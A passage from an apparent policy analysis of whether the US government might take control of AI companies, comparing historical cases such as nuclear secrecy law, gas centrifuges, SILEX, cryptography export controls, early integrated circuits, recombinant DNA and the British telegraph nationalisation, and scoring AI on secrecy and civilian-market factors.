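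The government could rescue a company without taking control of it, by lending money, guaranteeing a minimum volume of orders or buying nonvoting shares. President Trump's interest in AI stakes suggests that the government might want some return. American precedents include the bank rescue of the 1930s, in which, Field notes, Jesse Jones's Reconstruction Finance Corporation rebuilt the banks' capital with loans and purchases of preferred stock, and made a profit. In 2009 the Treasury took about 61 percent of General Motors, and it sold its last shares in 2013.

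Some rescues last longer, and the British state kept Rolls-Royce until 1987. In a long funding shortage, officials might have to keep an AI developer for years if the military could not do without it and no private buyer wanted it, much as they kept the rubber plants until the market recovered. A funding crisis is therefore one of the more plausible routes to state ownership of an American AI company, but it would probably have to be much worse than the sell-off of late 2026.

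## Secrecy: whether private owners can be trusted with the knowledge

When the harm comes from knowledge spreading, officials have to act before a leak, because they cannot take back a dangerous design once someone has published it. This gives them a reason to control even a company that is solvent and does good work. If a government instead takes over a company because investors have abandoned it, it can sell the company when they return.

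Ordinary commercial law does little to keep strategic knowledge secret. Patents make secrecy harder because inventors must publish how their inventions work in exchange for exclusive rights, and a hostile state will use the description and ignore the rights. A secrecy contract binds only the people who sign it, and a court can award damages for a breach but can't make the information secret again. Companies want to keep trade secrets from competitors, but a good price from a foreign customer gives them a reason to sell what the state wants kept secret.

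A state can respond by classifying the field. The company then keeps its technology, but its staff commit a crime if they tell an unauthorized person how it works. The state can also close the field to private firms, which counts as a takeover, so that fewer people learn the secret.

Secrecy works only if few people know the secret and nobody beyond the state's reach makes the same discovery independently. A physical bottleneck, such as a rare material or a very large plant, also helps a great deal, because a spy who has the design still cannot use it. The coding rule for this variable covers whether a technology needed secrecy but not whether secrecy was possible, which the cases suggest is a serious omission.

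### Nuclear fission

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers on uranium fission. The effort failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the leading French laboratory. But by June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers before publication.

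Withholding one of the papers may have affected the war. The paper reported that graphite would be excellent for slowing neutrons in a reactor. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the government's rules, German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water instead. They never had enough of it for their key experiments.

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded from their silence that the Americans had made the subject secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. The historian David Holloway tells this story in a passage included in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

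Secrecy also slowed the American project. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that the rule against sharing information between research groups had kept Americans from realizing in 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who could talk to one another more freely, worked it out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay, the United States would probably have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. He was arguing against the rules, so he may have overstated their effect.

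#### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. One witness warned that the two overlapped "in indescribable confusion." After news broke in early 1946 of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada, McMahon's committee dropped the distinction.

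The Atomic Energy Act of August 1, 1946 transferred the atomic program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The government kept control of the whole field, from uranium ore to finished weapons. Congress also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

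Under the Atomic Energy Act, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is "born classified," meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it until an official acts to release it. Elsewhere in American government, information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. The definition has no exception for private citizens. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of someone who scribbles a weapon design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim a right to seize.

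The report of McMahon's committee, quoted by the House Committee, described the atomic secrets as "matters of science and engineering that other nations can and will discover." The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than many American officials had expected. By 1953 companies were also pressing for access to reactor technology. In February 1954 President Eisenhower told Congress that restrictions based on an American monopoly no longer made sense.

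The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under license. They could also see certain kinds of Restricted Data if they followed the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. Companies could not own the nuclear fuel until 1964, and the government kept weapons and uranium enrichment for itself.

Congress could accept the risk of releasing reactor technology because a bomb requires much more than knowledge. A 1980 article in the George Washington Law Review, which the House committee reprinted, argued that the main obstacles to building one are getting skilled staff, expensive plants, and plutonium or enriched uranium. The later record is consistent with this. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. Treaties and alliances are a large part of the reason, and the treaties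 relied on inspectors' ability to count and measure nuclear material.

### The private gas centrifuges

A cheaper way to enrich uranium would weaken this bottleneck. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. US government plants enriched uranium by pushing a uranium gas through porous barriers, which took enormous buildings and as much electricity as a large city uses. A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Centrifuges need far less space and power, so they are much easier to hide.

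According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009), the United States led in centrifuge design at first but dropped the technology midway through the Manhattan Project. Officials later decided that centrifuges could not compete with the existing plants. Five years after that decision, American spies learned that Soviet engineers had made important advances.

By 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission was worried because its staff thought it would "not be too difficult" to build a secret centrifuge plant for weapons-grade uranium, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). West German and Dutch programs were uncontrolled at the time, and Brazil had already bought several machines. Classifying American research would achieve little if the Germans and Dutch kept publishing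 theirs.

Secretary of State Christian Herter therefore led an effort to have the allies classify their work as well. News of the negotiations leaked, and on October 11, 1960, the New York Times ran a front-page story about them. As the National Security Archive notes, such coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

Under the 1954 Act, the Commission gave four American companies permits to see classified data for their own centrifuge research. In the mid-to-late 1960s it asked all four to stop, and they did.

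Centrifuges improved so much between 1961 and 1967 that a private workshop with a good design became far more dangerous. Aftergood (2012), in *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department*, reports that a centrifuge's annual capacity rose over that period from 0.39 to 30 separative work units, the unit engineers use to measure enrichment. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a common yardstick for one bomb, takes roughly 5,000 units. That would have required almost 13,000 machines running for a year in 1961, but only about 170 in 1967.

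#### A request with little law behind it

The Commission was unsure it had the legal power to control what private companies discovered. From 1964 its lawyers tried to write a regulation for what they called Private Restricted Data. The Commission's chief historian, Richard Hewlett, described the attempt in a study the House Committee published with its report.

Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, raised the first objection in June 1965. He said that controlling private data would have been a drastic step, which he would have expected Congress to mention. He thought the Act covered only people who got data through a government contract or license. The Commission's lawyer replied that Congress in 1946 had cared above all about protecting the secret of the bomb. When the Commission published a draft regulation in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called it an unconstitutional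 restriction on free speech. The Commission shelved the regulation in 1969 without settling the question.

The four companies could therefore have gone to court with a decent argument. They probably had good commercial reasons not to. The Commission had issued their permits, ran every enrichment plant in the country, and awarded much of the nuclear industry's work.

This case is the clearest test of the secrecy variable because most of the other variables favored leaving the companies alone. The companies were spending their own money in peacetime and expected to sell fuel to civilian power stations. The state closed the field to them anyway and still controlled it ten years later, which makes this a takeover even though the government bought nothing.

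The Commission may also have had motives other than secrecy. The government had spent about $2 billion on its three enrichment plants, and private centrifuges might have undercut them. The companies had also used government data from the start. Enrichment was already a state monopoly, and defending a monopoly is politically easier than creating one.

The Commission could restrain four American companies, but closing the American field had limited success in stopping the technology from spreading. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to build centrifuge plants together. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor outside the Commission's authority, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program.

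American industry also lost a market because of the secrecy. In the early 1970s the government reversed its policy and invited companies into the enrichment business, but they did not build a centrifuge plant. The government canceled its own centrifuge plant in 1985. The first commercial centrifuge plant in the United States opened in New Mexico in 2010 and belonged to Urenco, the company formed under the European agreement.

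### SILEX and classification without takeover

A later enrichment technology had a different outcome under the same law. In 1992 Australian scientists developed SILEX, short for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. The process uses a laser to pick out one isotope of uranium and was expected to be cheaper than centrifuges. An American enrichment company, USEC, acquired rights to it.

On June 26, 2001, the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers over nuclear information, classified parts of SILEX as Restricted Data. A department official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest it. Under a department rule in place since 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary could classify privately generated information, and only in writing.

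In *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, Aftergood (2007) described SILEX as an extremely rare case in American classification policy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) later reported in a correction that officials remembered at least two other such cases. One was a similar laser process. The other came from KMS, a private company in Michigan that was using lasers to set off small fusion reactions around 1970.

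The Commission had handled cases like KMS with a contract that paid the company nothing but gave the government a legal basis for controlling what the company discovered. In 1972 the Commission also told anyone working on a new way to separate isotopes to report it once the process worked. Isotope separation research is therefore unrestricted at first and becomes secret when it shows a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities.

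The government classified SILEX but did not take it over. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric and Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, despite objections from arms control groups. The companies never built it, but the technology is still in private hands.

SILEX was at least as sensitive as the centrifuges of the 1960s, so the need for secrecy can't explain why the government treated them differently. By 2001 the government had established procedures for letting cleared private employees work with nuclear secrets. It was also trying to leave the enrichment business and had sold USEC to investors in 1998. Officials have less need to take over a company when they can reliably classify its knowledge.

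### The Invention Secrecy Act

Outside nuclear technology, the main American law for keeping private inventions secret is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies. If the head of an agency believes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can go to prison. Agencies review each order every year and can renew it indefinitely.

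The law grew out of wartime practice. Congress first authorized secrecy orders in 1917. It passed the 1951 Act during the Korean War and let existing orders run until six months after President Truman's national emergency ended, a period that lasted until 1979.

The number of secrecy orders in force rose from 3,435 in the summer of 1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then fell and stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. In recent years it has been around 6,000. Most of the orders cover work by the government's own laboratories and contractors rather than by private inventors, whom officials in 1980 called "John Does."

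The House Committee found the system unfair to these outsiders. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors could ask for compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders requested. The department had denied ten of them. Its lawyers argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government did not buy.

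Some products can be sold without revealing how to make them. The committee's report gives the example of a copper-based paint, developed by the Navy during the Second World War, that let ships stay at sea for 18 months without losing much speed. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer said he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy him to work out the recipe in a reasonable time, but a patent application contained "the complete story."

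The Act applies only to people who file for patents, so it doesn't cover a scientist who publishes in a journal instead or a company that keeps its invention as a trade secret.

### Public-key cryptography

The Invention Secrecy Act had little chance of stopping public-key cryptography, because the researchers published first. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key in advance, often by courier. Public-key cryptography let strangers agree on a key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they said.

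In one version, Alice and Bob publicly agree on a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. Alice picks a secret number *a* and sends Bob the remainder when *g^a* is divided by *p*. Bob picks a secret number *b* and sends her the remainder for *g^b*. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and divides by *p* again. Both get the same remainder, that of *g^(ab)*, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees the two remainders they exchanged but would have to work backward to *a* or *b*, which takes far too long on any ordinary computer if the numbers are well chosen.

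British intelligence had public-key cryptography before anyone else. James Ellis of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical versions in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

GCHQ had few people to watch, and none of them talked, but this did not stop outside researchers from making similar discoveries. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the key exchange that Williamson had found. A year later, three researchers at MIT had a system much like the one Cocks had found. The British lead over the open literature had lasted two to four years, and the Americans received the later academic and commercial credit.

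#### Secrecy orders and warnings

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the United States, feared that good encryption would spread abroad and prevent it from reading them. It tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a planned symposium might violate munitions export rules. Vermeer attributes this warning to the agency itself, although Meyer had written as an individual member of the institute. The press treated the warning as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings.

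In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions by private researchers working in the open. One was an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had applied to patent. The other was a voice scrambler for radios, designed by a group in Seattle. Neither was a public-key system. The government withdrew both orders before the end of the year, after protests from Davida's university and critical press coverage.

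The NSA then tried persuasion, meeting academics through the American Council on Education in 1979. They agreed that some review of cryptography papers was legitimate, within limits. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that the agency was trying to extend the nuclear "born secret" idea to cryptography by agreement instead of law. Vermeer thinks this worked for a while because the researchers accepted the government's reasons, and that it broke down when officials stopped consulting them.

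#### The Clipper chip

For the next two decades, the government relied mainly on export controls. It classed encryption products as munitions and generally let companies sell strong ones abroad only if authorized officials could get a copy of the key. These controls became harder to defend as banks and online shops came to depend on encryption.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed applying the same idea to telephones in the United States with the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt calls with a secret NSA method, and two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. With a court order, investigators could combine the halves and listen. Companies disliked the proposal, and foreign buyers had no reason to want a telephone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could get around the key-recovery feature and still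 use the encryption. Few people bought the product, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

A 1996 National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Courts were also beginning to treat computer code as protected speech. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption products after a single review.

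Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though determined users, including those who worried officials most, could still get it. The controls also did lasting damage, because engineers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and attackers could exploit them years later.

Cryptography and centrifuges both count as needing secrecy under the coding rules, but the American state closed only the centrifuge field. A centrifuge program needs special materials, precision machinery and a supply of uranium gas, and in the 1960s the government knew which few American companies had one. Anyone with a computer and a copy of Diffie and Hellman's paper could write encryption software, so the state had no small group of owners to take over, and the method would have remained public even if it had taken over any one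 company.

### Scoring AI

Under the coding rules, AI did not need secrecy at birth. Google researchers published the basic design of today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI described GPT-3 in an open paper in 2020. These systems wrote fluent text but would have given a hostile state little military capability. OpenAI did withhold the full version of an earlier model, GPT-2, for most of 2019, but mainly because it feared spam and fake news.

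AI would score yes on this factor if coded today, because of what the strongest 2026 models can do. According to Anthropic, a preview version of its top model found serious security flaws in all the main operating systems and web browsers without human help. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that this kind of ability reportedly led to the June 2026 licensing order. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, for only about £65 per attempt.

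Whether secrecy could work is a harder question, and the answer differs between a model and the methods used to make it.

#### Unreleased models and theft

A developer can keep an unreleased model secret fairly well. The model is a very large file on the company's servers, outsiders cannot query it, and few employees need to copy it. The methods are harder to protect because thousands of people work at the leading laboratories, many move to competitors, and a good idea can be explained in a conversation. A Google memo that leaked in 2023 said the company had "no moat" against its rivals.

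Theft is a danger in both cases. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese firms. Someone who stole a finished model would gain even more, and would avoid most of the physical bottleneck, because running a model takes far fewer chips than the enormous number needed to train it.

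That bottleneck also does not stop China, the country from which American officials most want to keep the technology. China is one of two countries that, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, together control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. This concentration keeps most of the world from training its own systems.

#### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a strong model's abilities by buying access to it. In distillation, the competitor sends the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without ever seeing the original file. This takes a large number of accounts, which the model's owner may notice and block, but they can be hard to spot because honest customers also send many questions.

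The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models (training their own models on the outputs) on an "industrial" scale. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

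The Navy could supply its paint without giving away the recipe, and a utility can buy laser-enriched uranium without learning how the process works. An AI model's answers, however, give away some of the ability that produced them. A state that wanted to keep a model secret would therefore have to keep it off the market, and the owner would lose most of the model's value. Classifying SILEX did not impose this loss on its owners, so their peaceful arrangement with the government may not carry over to AI.

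#### Open weights

Even perfect security at American companies would not stop other developers from reaching the same results. Some publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall those once people around the world have copied them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced such a model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. British and American government testers compared it with leading closed models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* gives the results:

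| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program through 41 recent browser-engine flaws | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Completed network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The gap is large on the hardest task and smaller on the others. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance. Still, a model that anyone could soon download had broken into a whole simulated network without help in one of ten tries.

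A government can judge how much time secrecy could gain by the size of the lead over rivals. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. A lead of some months gives defenders time to fix many software flaws before attackers have the same tools, but it is a weak reason to close a whole industry.

#### Cryptographic discoveries

AI companies have also begun to make discoveries that intelligence agencies would once have tried to keep secret. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that should resist quantum computers. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

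A panel of cryptographers found that the attack in Anthropic's papers does not break the new American encryption standards, but expects the attack to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). In the same week, American officials urged a faster move to those standards because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency said those discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

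Anthropic's results were published with an outside assessment, while the details of the other findings were kept secret and only the warning was released. Publication helps defenders more when a system is not yet widely used, because its designers can still change it, but it may help attackers first once people depend on the system. Officials and researchers had clashed over public-key cryptography, but in late 2026 both were trying to move users to safer systems. They would be divided again if a future model found a way to read a rival government's messages.

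#### What the law allows

American law gives officials little direct power to keep a private company's discovery secret. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications. For everything else, as Secrecy News explains, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Export licensing can stop a company from sharing a model with foreigners, even inside the United States, but it does not make the company's research a state secret.

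Officials who want to classify an AI company's work therefore have a reason to seek a contract with it. The leading developers already do some classified work for the government, and the Atomic Energy Commission's unpaid contracts show that such contracts need not cost much. But the company has to consent, and a developer that makes its money from public products would give up a great deal if the contract covered all its research. If the company refused, officials who thought secrecy essential would need either a law like the 1946 Act for AI or control of the company itself.

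## Civilian market: other buyers and other owners

A company can refuse a classified contract if other customers pay for its research and factories, because it doesn't need the state's money. As those customers order more, the state accounts for a smaller share of sales and finds it harder to dictate terms. Businesses that rely on the product and voters who use it every day would also be harmed if the government ran it badly or reserved it for the armed forces. A takeover would then disrupt a large part of the economy, even though officials could usually meet the state's needs by buying the product.

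This protection depends on customers being reasonably content. If they think prices are too high and have no other supplier, they may ask the state to take over the company. Civilian demand helped keep American chipmakers private, but in Britain it led to the state takeover of the telegraph companies.

### Integrated circuits

In September 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a complete electronic circuit made from a single piece of semiconductor. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988) reports that Kilby had no government funding but knew of the military's interest. The Army, Navy and Air Force were all paying for research on smaller electronics, but Kilby's design did not fit any of their programs. The Army alone spent $26 million on a different approach, mainly at RCA.

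Private buyers were skeptical at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. Large-scale production began because of two government decisions. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the prototype of the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon afterward the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. Civilian sales then grew much faster than government sales, as figures in Slomovic's study show:

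| Year | Total shipments | Shipments to the federal government | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The figures for government purchases of early integrated circuits include NASA and other civilian agencies as well as the military, which is often said to have bought nearly all the circuits. The federal amounts for 1962 to 1964 are estimates. The trade magazine Electronics World (1965) supports the overall picture, putting total sales at $40 million in 1964 and reporting that the government had at first been the only customer.

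Slomovic's figures for the late 1970s cover only semiconductors as a whole, including separate transistors. The federal government bought 12 percent of them in 1977, down from 48 percent in 1960. In another series, military and aerospace buyers accounted for 10 percent in 1979. The two series disagree widely for some earlier years (12 percent against about 25 percent in 1972), but both end at about a tenth. The second series leaves out chips that companies such as IBM made for their own use, so the military's share of all American production was probably lower.

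#### The military's lost leverage

The military could shape the semiconductor industry because it was the main customer. In the middle and late 1950s it paid roughly twice as much as private buyers for semiconductor devices. It also wanted a second supplier for important parts, which spread technical knowledge among companies. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor division and shared credit for the integrated circuit, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million from the government had led to about $100 million of research and development spending.

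By the late 1970s many chipmakers no longer wanted military business. The military needed chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and it expected companies to keep making the same chip as long as a weapon stayed in service. Its orders were also small and unpredictable. The chips in weapons fell behind those in commercial products, and in 1979 the Defense Department started a program to develop very fast chips of its own. The program's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion.

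Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out despite the large sums the department offered, partly because security rules might have restricted what they could sell elsewhere. The companies that joined spent about $300 million of their own money and wanted to use the results in commercial products, while the department wanted to keep those results from the Soviet Union. IBM combined the new technology with its proprietary designs, which the department could not make it share. In 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips.

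The industry feared military secrecy even before the integrated circuit was invented. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 without government money. It worried that the military would classify the invention, so it told the armed services about it only a week before the public announcement.

The growth of the civilian market cannot fully explain why chipmaking stayed private, because the government was the only buyer of integrated circuits in 1962 and still did not take over the industry. Even then, the manufacturers did not depend on the government, because they also made transistors, and private customers bought about half of all American semiconductors in 1960. Integrated circuits therefore count as having a civilian market at birth. The government could also choose among several competing suppliers, so it had little to gain from owning one.

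Civilian demand explains more about the following decades. By 1979 the government used only about a tenth of the chip industry's output, and to secure it through a takeover, it would have had to run an industry that also supplied makers of computers, cars and calculators. When Japanese competition later threatened American chipmakers, the government subsidized them rather than taking them over. It put $100 million a year into Sematech, a research consortium headed by Noyce, and the member companies added $150 million.

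### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA had a promising market but hardly any industry when the government first had to decide how to handle it. Biologists worried that bacteria carrying new combinations of genes might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better. According to a later account cited by Vermeer, academic and industrial laboratories all observed this pause.

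In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide whether to end the pause. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and government officials also took part. They agreed that the research should continue with restrictions. The National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on their recommendations, requiring stricter physical containment for experiments with a higher estimated danger.

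In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend the guidelines from federally funded laboratories to private companies. It passed none, but companies generally followed the guidelines voluntarily. Genentech, founded in 1976, worked with academic partners to produce human insulin in bacteria in 1978. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically modified organisms, and Genentech sold shares to the public. The Food and Drug Administration approved the insulin in 1982. Most of the industry therefore developed under existing guidelines.

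Recombinant DNA counts as having a civilian market because drug companies were already selling insulin from pigs and cattle, which the new method could replace. It does not count as militarily salient because the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and signed the international treaty against them in 1972, and its armed forces were not publicly asking for gene splicing. Both variables favored private ownership, so we cannot tell from this case how much each one mattered.

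The timing suggests that biotechnology's low military importance at first mattered more than its civilian market. In 1975 it had no products on sale and few companies to lobby against a state monopoly, but no powerful agency wanted one either. Private gas centrifuges also had only a prospective civilian market, making fuel for power stations, and the state closed that field because of the danger of weapons. Once patients and investors depended on biotechnology, Congress had a much stronger reason to leave it in private hands.

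The Soviet Union is a partial comparison. It signed the same treaty but secretly used genetic engineering in a large biological weapons program during the 1970s and 1980s. Military interest evidently could bring the technology under close state control, but the Soviet state already owned nearly all industry, so its example is weak evidence of what the US government would have done.

### The British telegraph

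The British state took over the telegraph in peacetime, with little military reason. Decades earlier, officials had told the inventor Francis Ronalds that the existing semaphore system met their needs in war, according to Meyer's *The British State Telegraphs* (1907). By the 1860s merchants, stockbrokers and newspapers depended on the private companies' network, and they led the campaign for a state takeover.

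Britain's chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had been asking for a flat telegraph rate since 1856. They briefly got one in 1861, when the new United Kingdom Telegraph Company began charging one shilling for twenty words over any distance, and the two established companies had to match that price wherever they competed with it. In 1865 all three companies agreed to charge more for longer distances. The price of a message from London to Edinburgh rose from one shilling to two, and the campaign for nationalization grew.

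That September the postmaster general asked Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, to study the idea. Scudamore reported complaints about high prices, delays, and offices that were far from business districts and open for too few hours. Many districts had no telegraph. He contrasted Britain with Belgium and Switzerland, where the state ran the telegraph and prices were low. In 1866 Belgians sent one telegram for every 37 letters, while the British sent one for every 121.

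Newspapers also complained about the telegraph companies, which collected the news as well as transmitting it, so editors had to take whatever the companies chose to send. In July 1868 George Ward Hunt, the chancellor of the exchequer, told Parliament that the companies had threatened customers over their position on the nationalization bill (Hansard). Under the government's plan, newspapers would collect the news themselves and the Post Office would only transmit it.

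#### Was the service really that bad?

Meyer, an economist who opposed nationalization, thought Scudamore's case was weak. The United Kingdom company had charged a shilling for four years without paying a dividend, and a company that served only London and charged even less never covered its operating costs. Scudamore's figures for the British network also left out many lines owned by railways. The low prices he admired in Belgium and Switzerland lost money on domestic messages, and profits from international traffic covered the losses.

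These are good reasons to doubt that the companies were exploiting their customers, but they do not prove that the public was getting the service it wanted. Company managers had said that lines to remote districts would not pay, but they admitted to a parliamentary committee that they meant the lines would be unprofitable for the companies. The Post Office already had buildings and clerks in those districts and could add a telegraph at little extra cost.

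Parliament passed the purchase act in 1868 under a Conservative government. The price was twenty years of the companies' current net profits. Hunt raised his estimate of the total from £4 million to £6 million, but the final cost was about £8 million. The largest company opposed nationalization, according to BT Archives, but it had received a generous offer and had few allies. Grace's Guide's *Postal Telegraphs* dates the transfer to January 28, 1870.

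The government at first saw no need to ban competitors. Hunt expected that owning all the existing networks would give the Post Office a "practical monopoly," and the committee voted 6 to 1 against a legal one. A Liberal government soon changed course, and an 1869 act gave the Post Office the exclusive right to send telegrams for payment. This right later proved to cover telephones and radio. Both parties supported the takeover, which combined buying the existing networks with banning competitors.

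Customers got much of what they had asked for. The Post Office charged one shilling per message over any distance, and its study of 7,000 messages in 1872 found that the average price was about half what the companies would have charged at their 1865 rates. But operating expenses later averaged more than 92 percent of revenue, although Scudamore had predicted 51 to 56 percent. The service began to support itself around 1880, and members of Parliament then overruled the government and cut the basic price nearly in half. *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2000) concludes that the state telegraph was cheap and accessible but soon ran a large deficit and held back the telephone industry.

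### Competitive markets and network monopolies

Chips and telegrams both had many civilian customers, but a computer maker that disliked one chip supplier's prices could try another. In 1964, according to Electronics World, Texas Instruments and Fairchild shared half of the market for integrated circuits, Motorola and Westinghouse had nearly 20 percent, and about twenty other companies competed for the rest. After 1865, a merchant in Edinburgh who disliked the telegraph rates could only send a letter instead or complain to his member of Parliament.

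In a competitive market, customers can switch to another seller, and a new company can enter without copying everything the others have built. A network monopoly arises when a single company, or a few companies that set prices together, control connections that would be very expensive to duplicate. The network also becomes more useful as it reaches more people, so small competitors struggle to attract customers.

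The economist William Stanley Jevons initially favored nationalizing the telegraph. In an essay from the 1860s, later collected in *Methods of Social Reform and Other Papers*, he argued that state management works best when the work is routine and benefits from a single coordinated system, the public can see failures immediately, and little capital is at stake. The Post Office met all of these conditions, and he thought the telegraph came close. Competing companies had built parallel wires and separate offices in the same cities, and one owner could combine them.

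Jevons was more cautious about costs than Scudamore. He warned against expecting very low telegram prices because two telegrams took an operator twice as long to send as one, while a postman could deliver two letters to a house as easily as one. Chipmaking fit his conditions for state control badly, because chip designs changed constantly, factories were expensive, and ordinary voters could not tell whether a chip was any good.

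A network monopoly makes state takeover more likely but not inevitable. Western Union dominated the American telegraph, and reformers tried for decades to bring it under the Post Office. They failed, though *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* credits them with pressuring the company to improve its service. The British government was more willing to own networks. In 1892, after complaints about poor service, it announced that it would buy the National Telephone Company's long-distance lines (*A History of the British Post Office (BPO)*). It took over the rest of the company's system twenty years later. American governments mostly regulated telephone prices instead.

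The difference between the two countries again suggests that politics matters, but the type of market helps explain what the public asked for. Telegraph customers wanted the state to provide a better service, while commercial users of encryption wanted it to leave them alone. A count of civilian customers would not capture this difference.

### Scoring AI

AI now has one of the largest civilian markets of any technology. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The company had hoped to reach a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026). In early December, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). In February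 2026, OpenAI counted more than 9 million paying business users.

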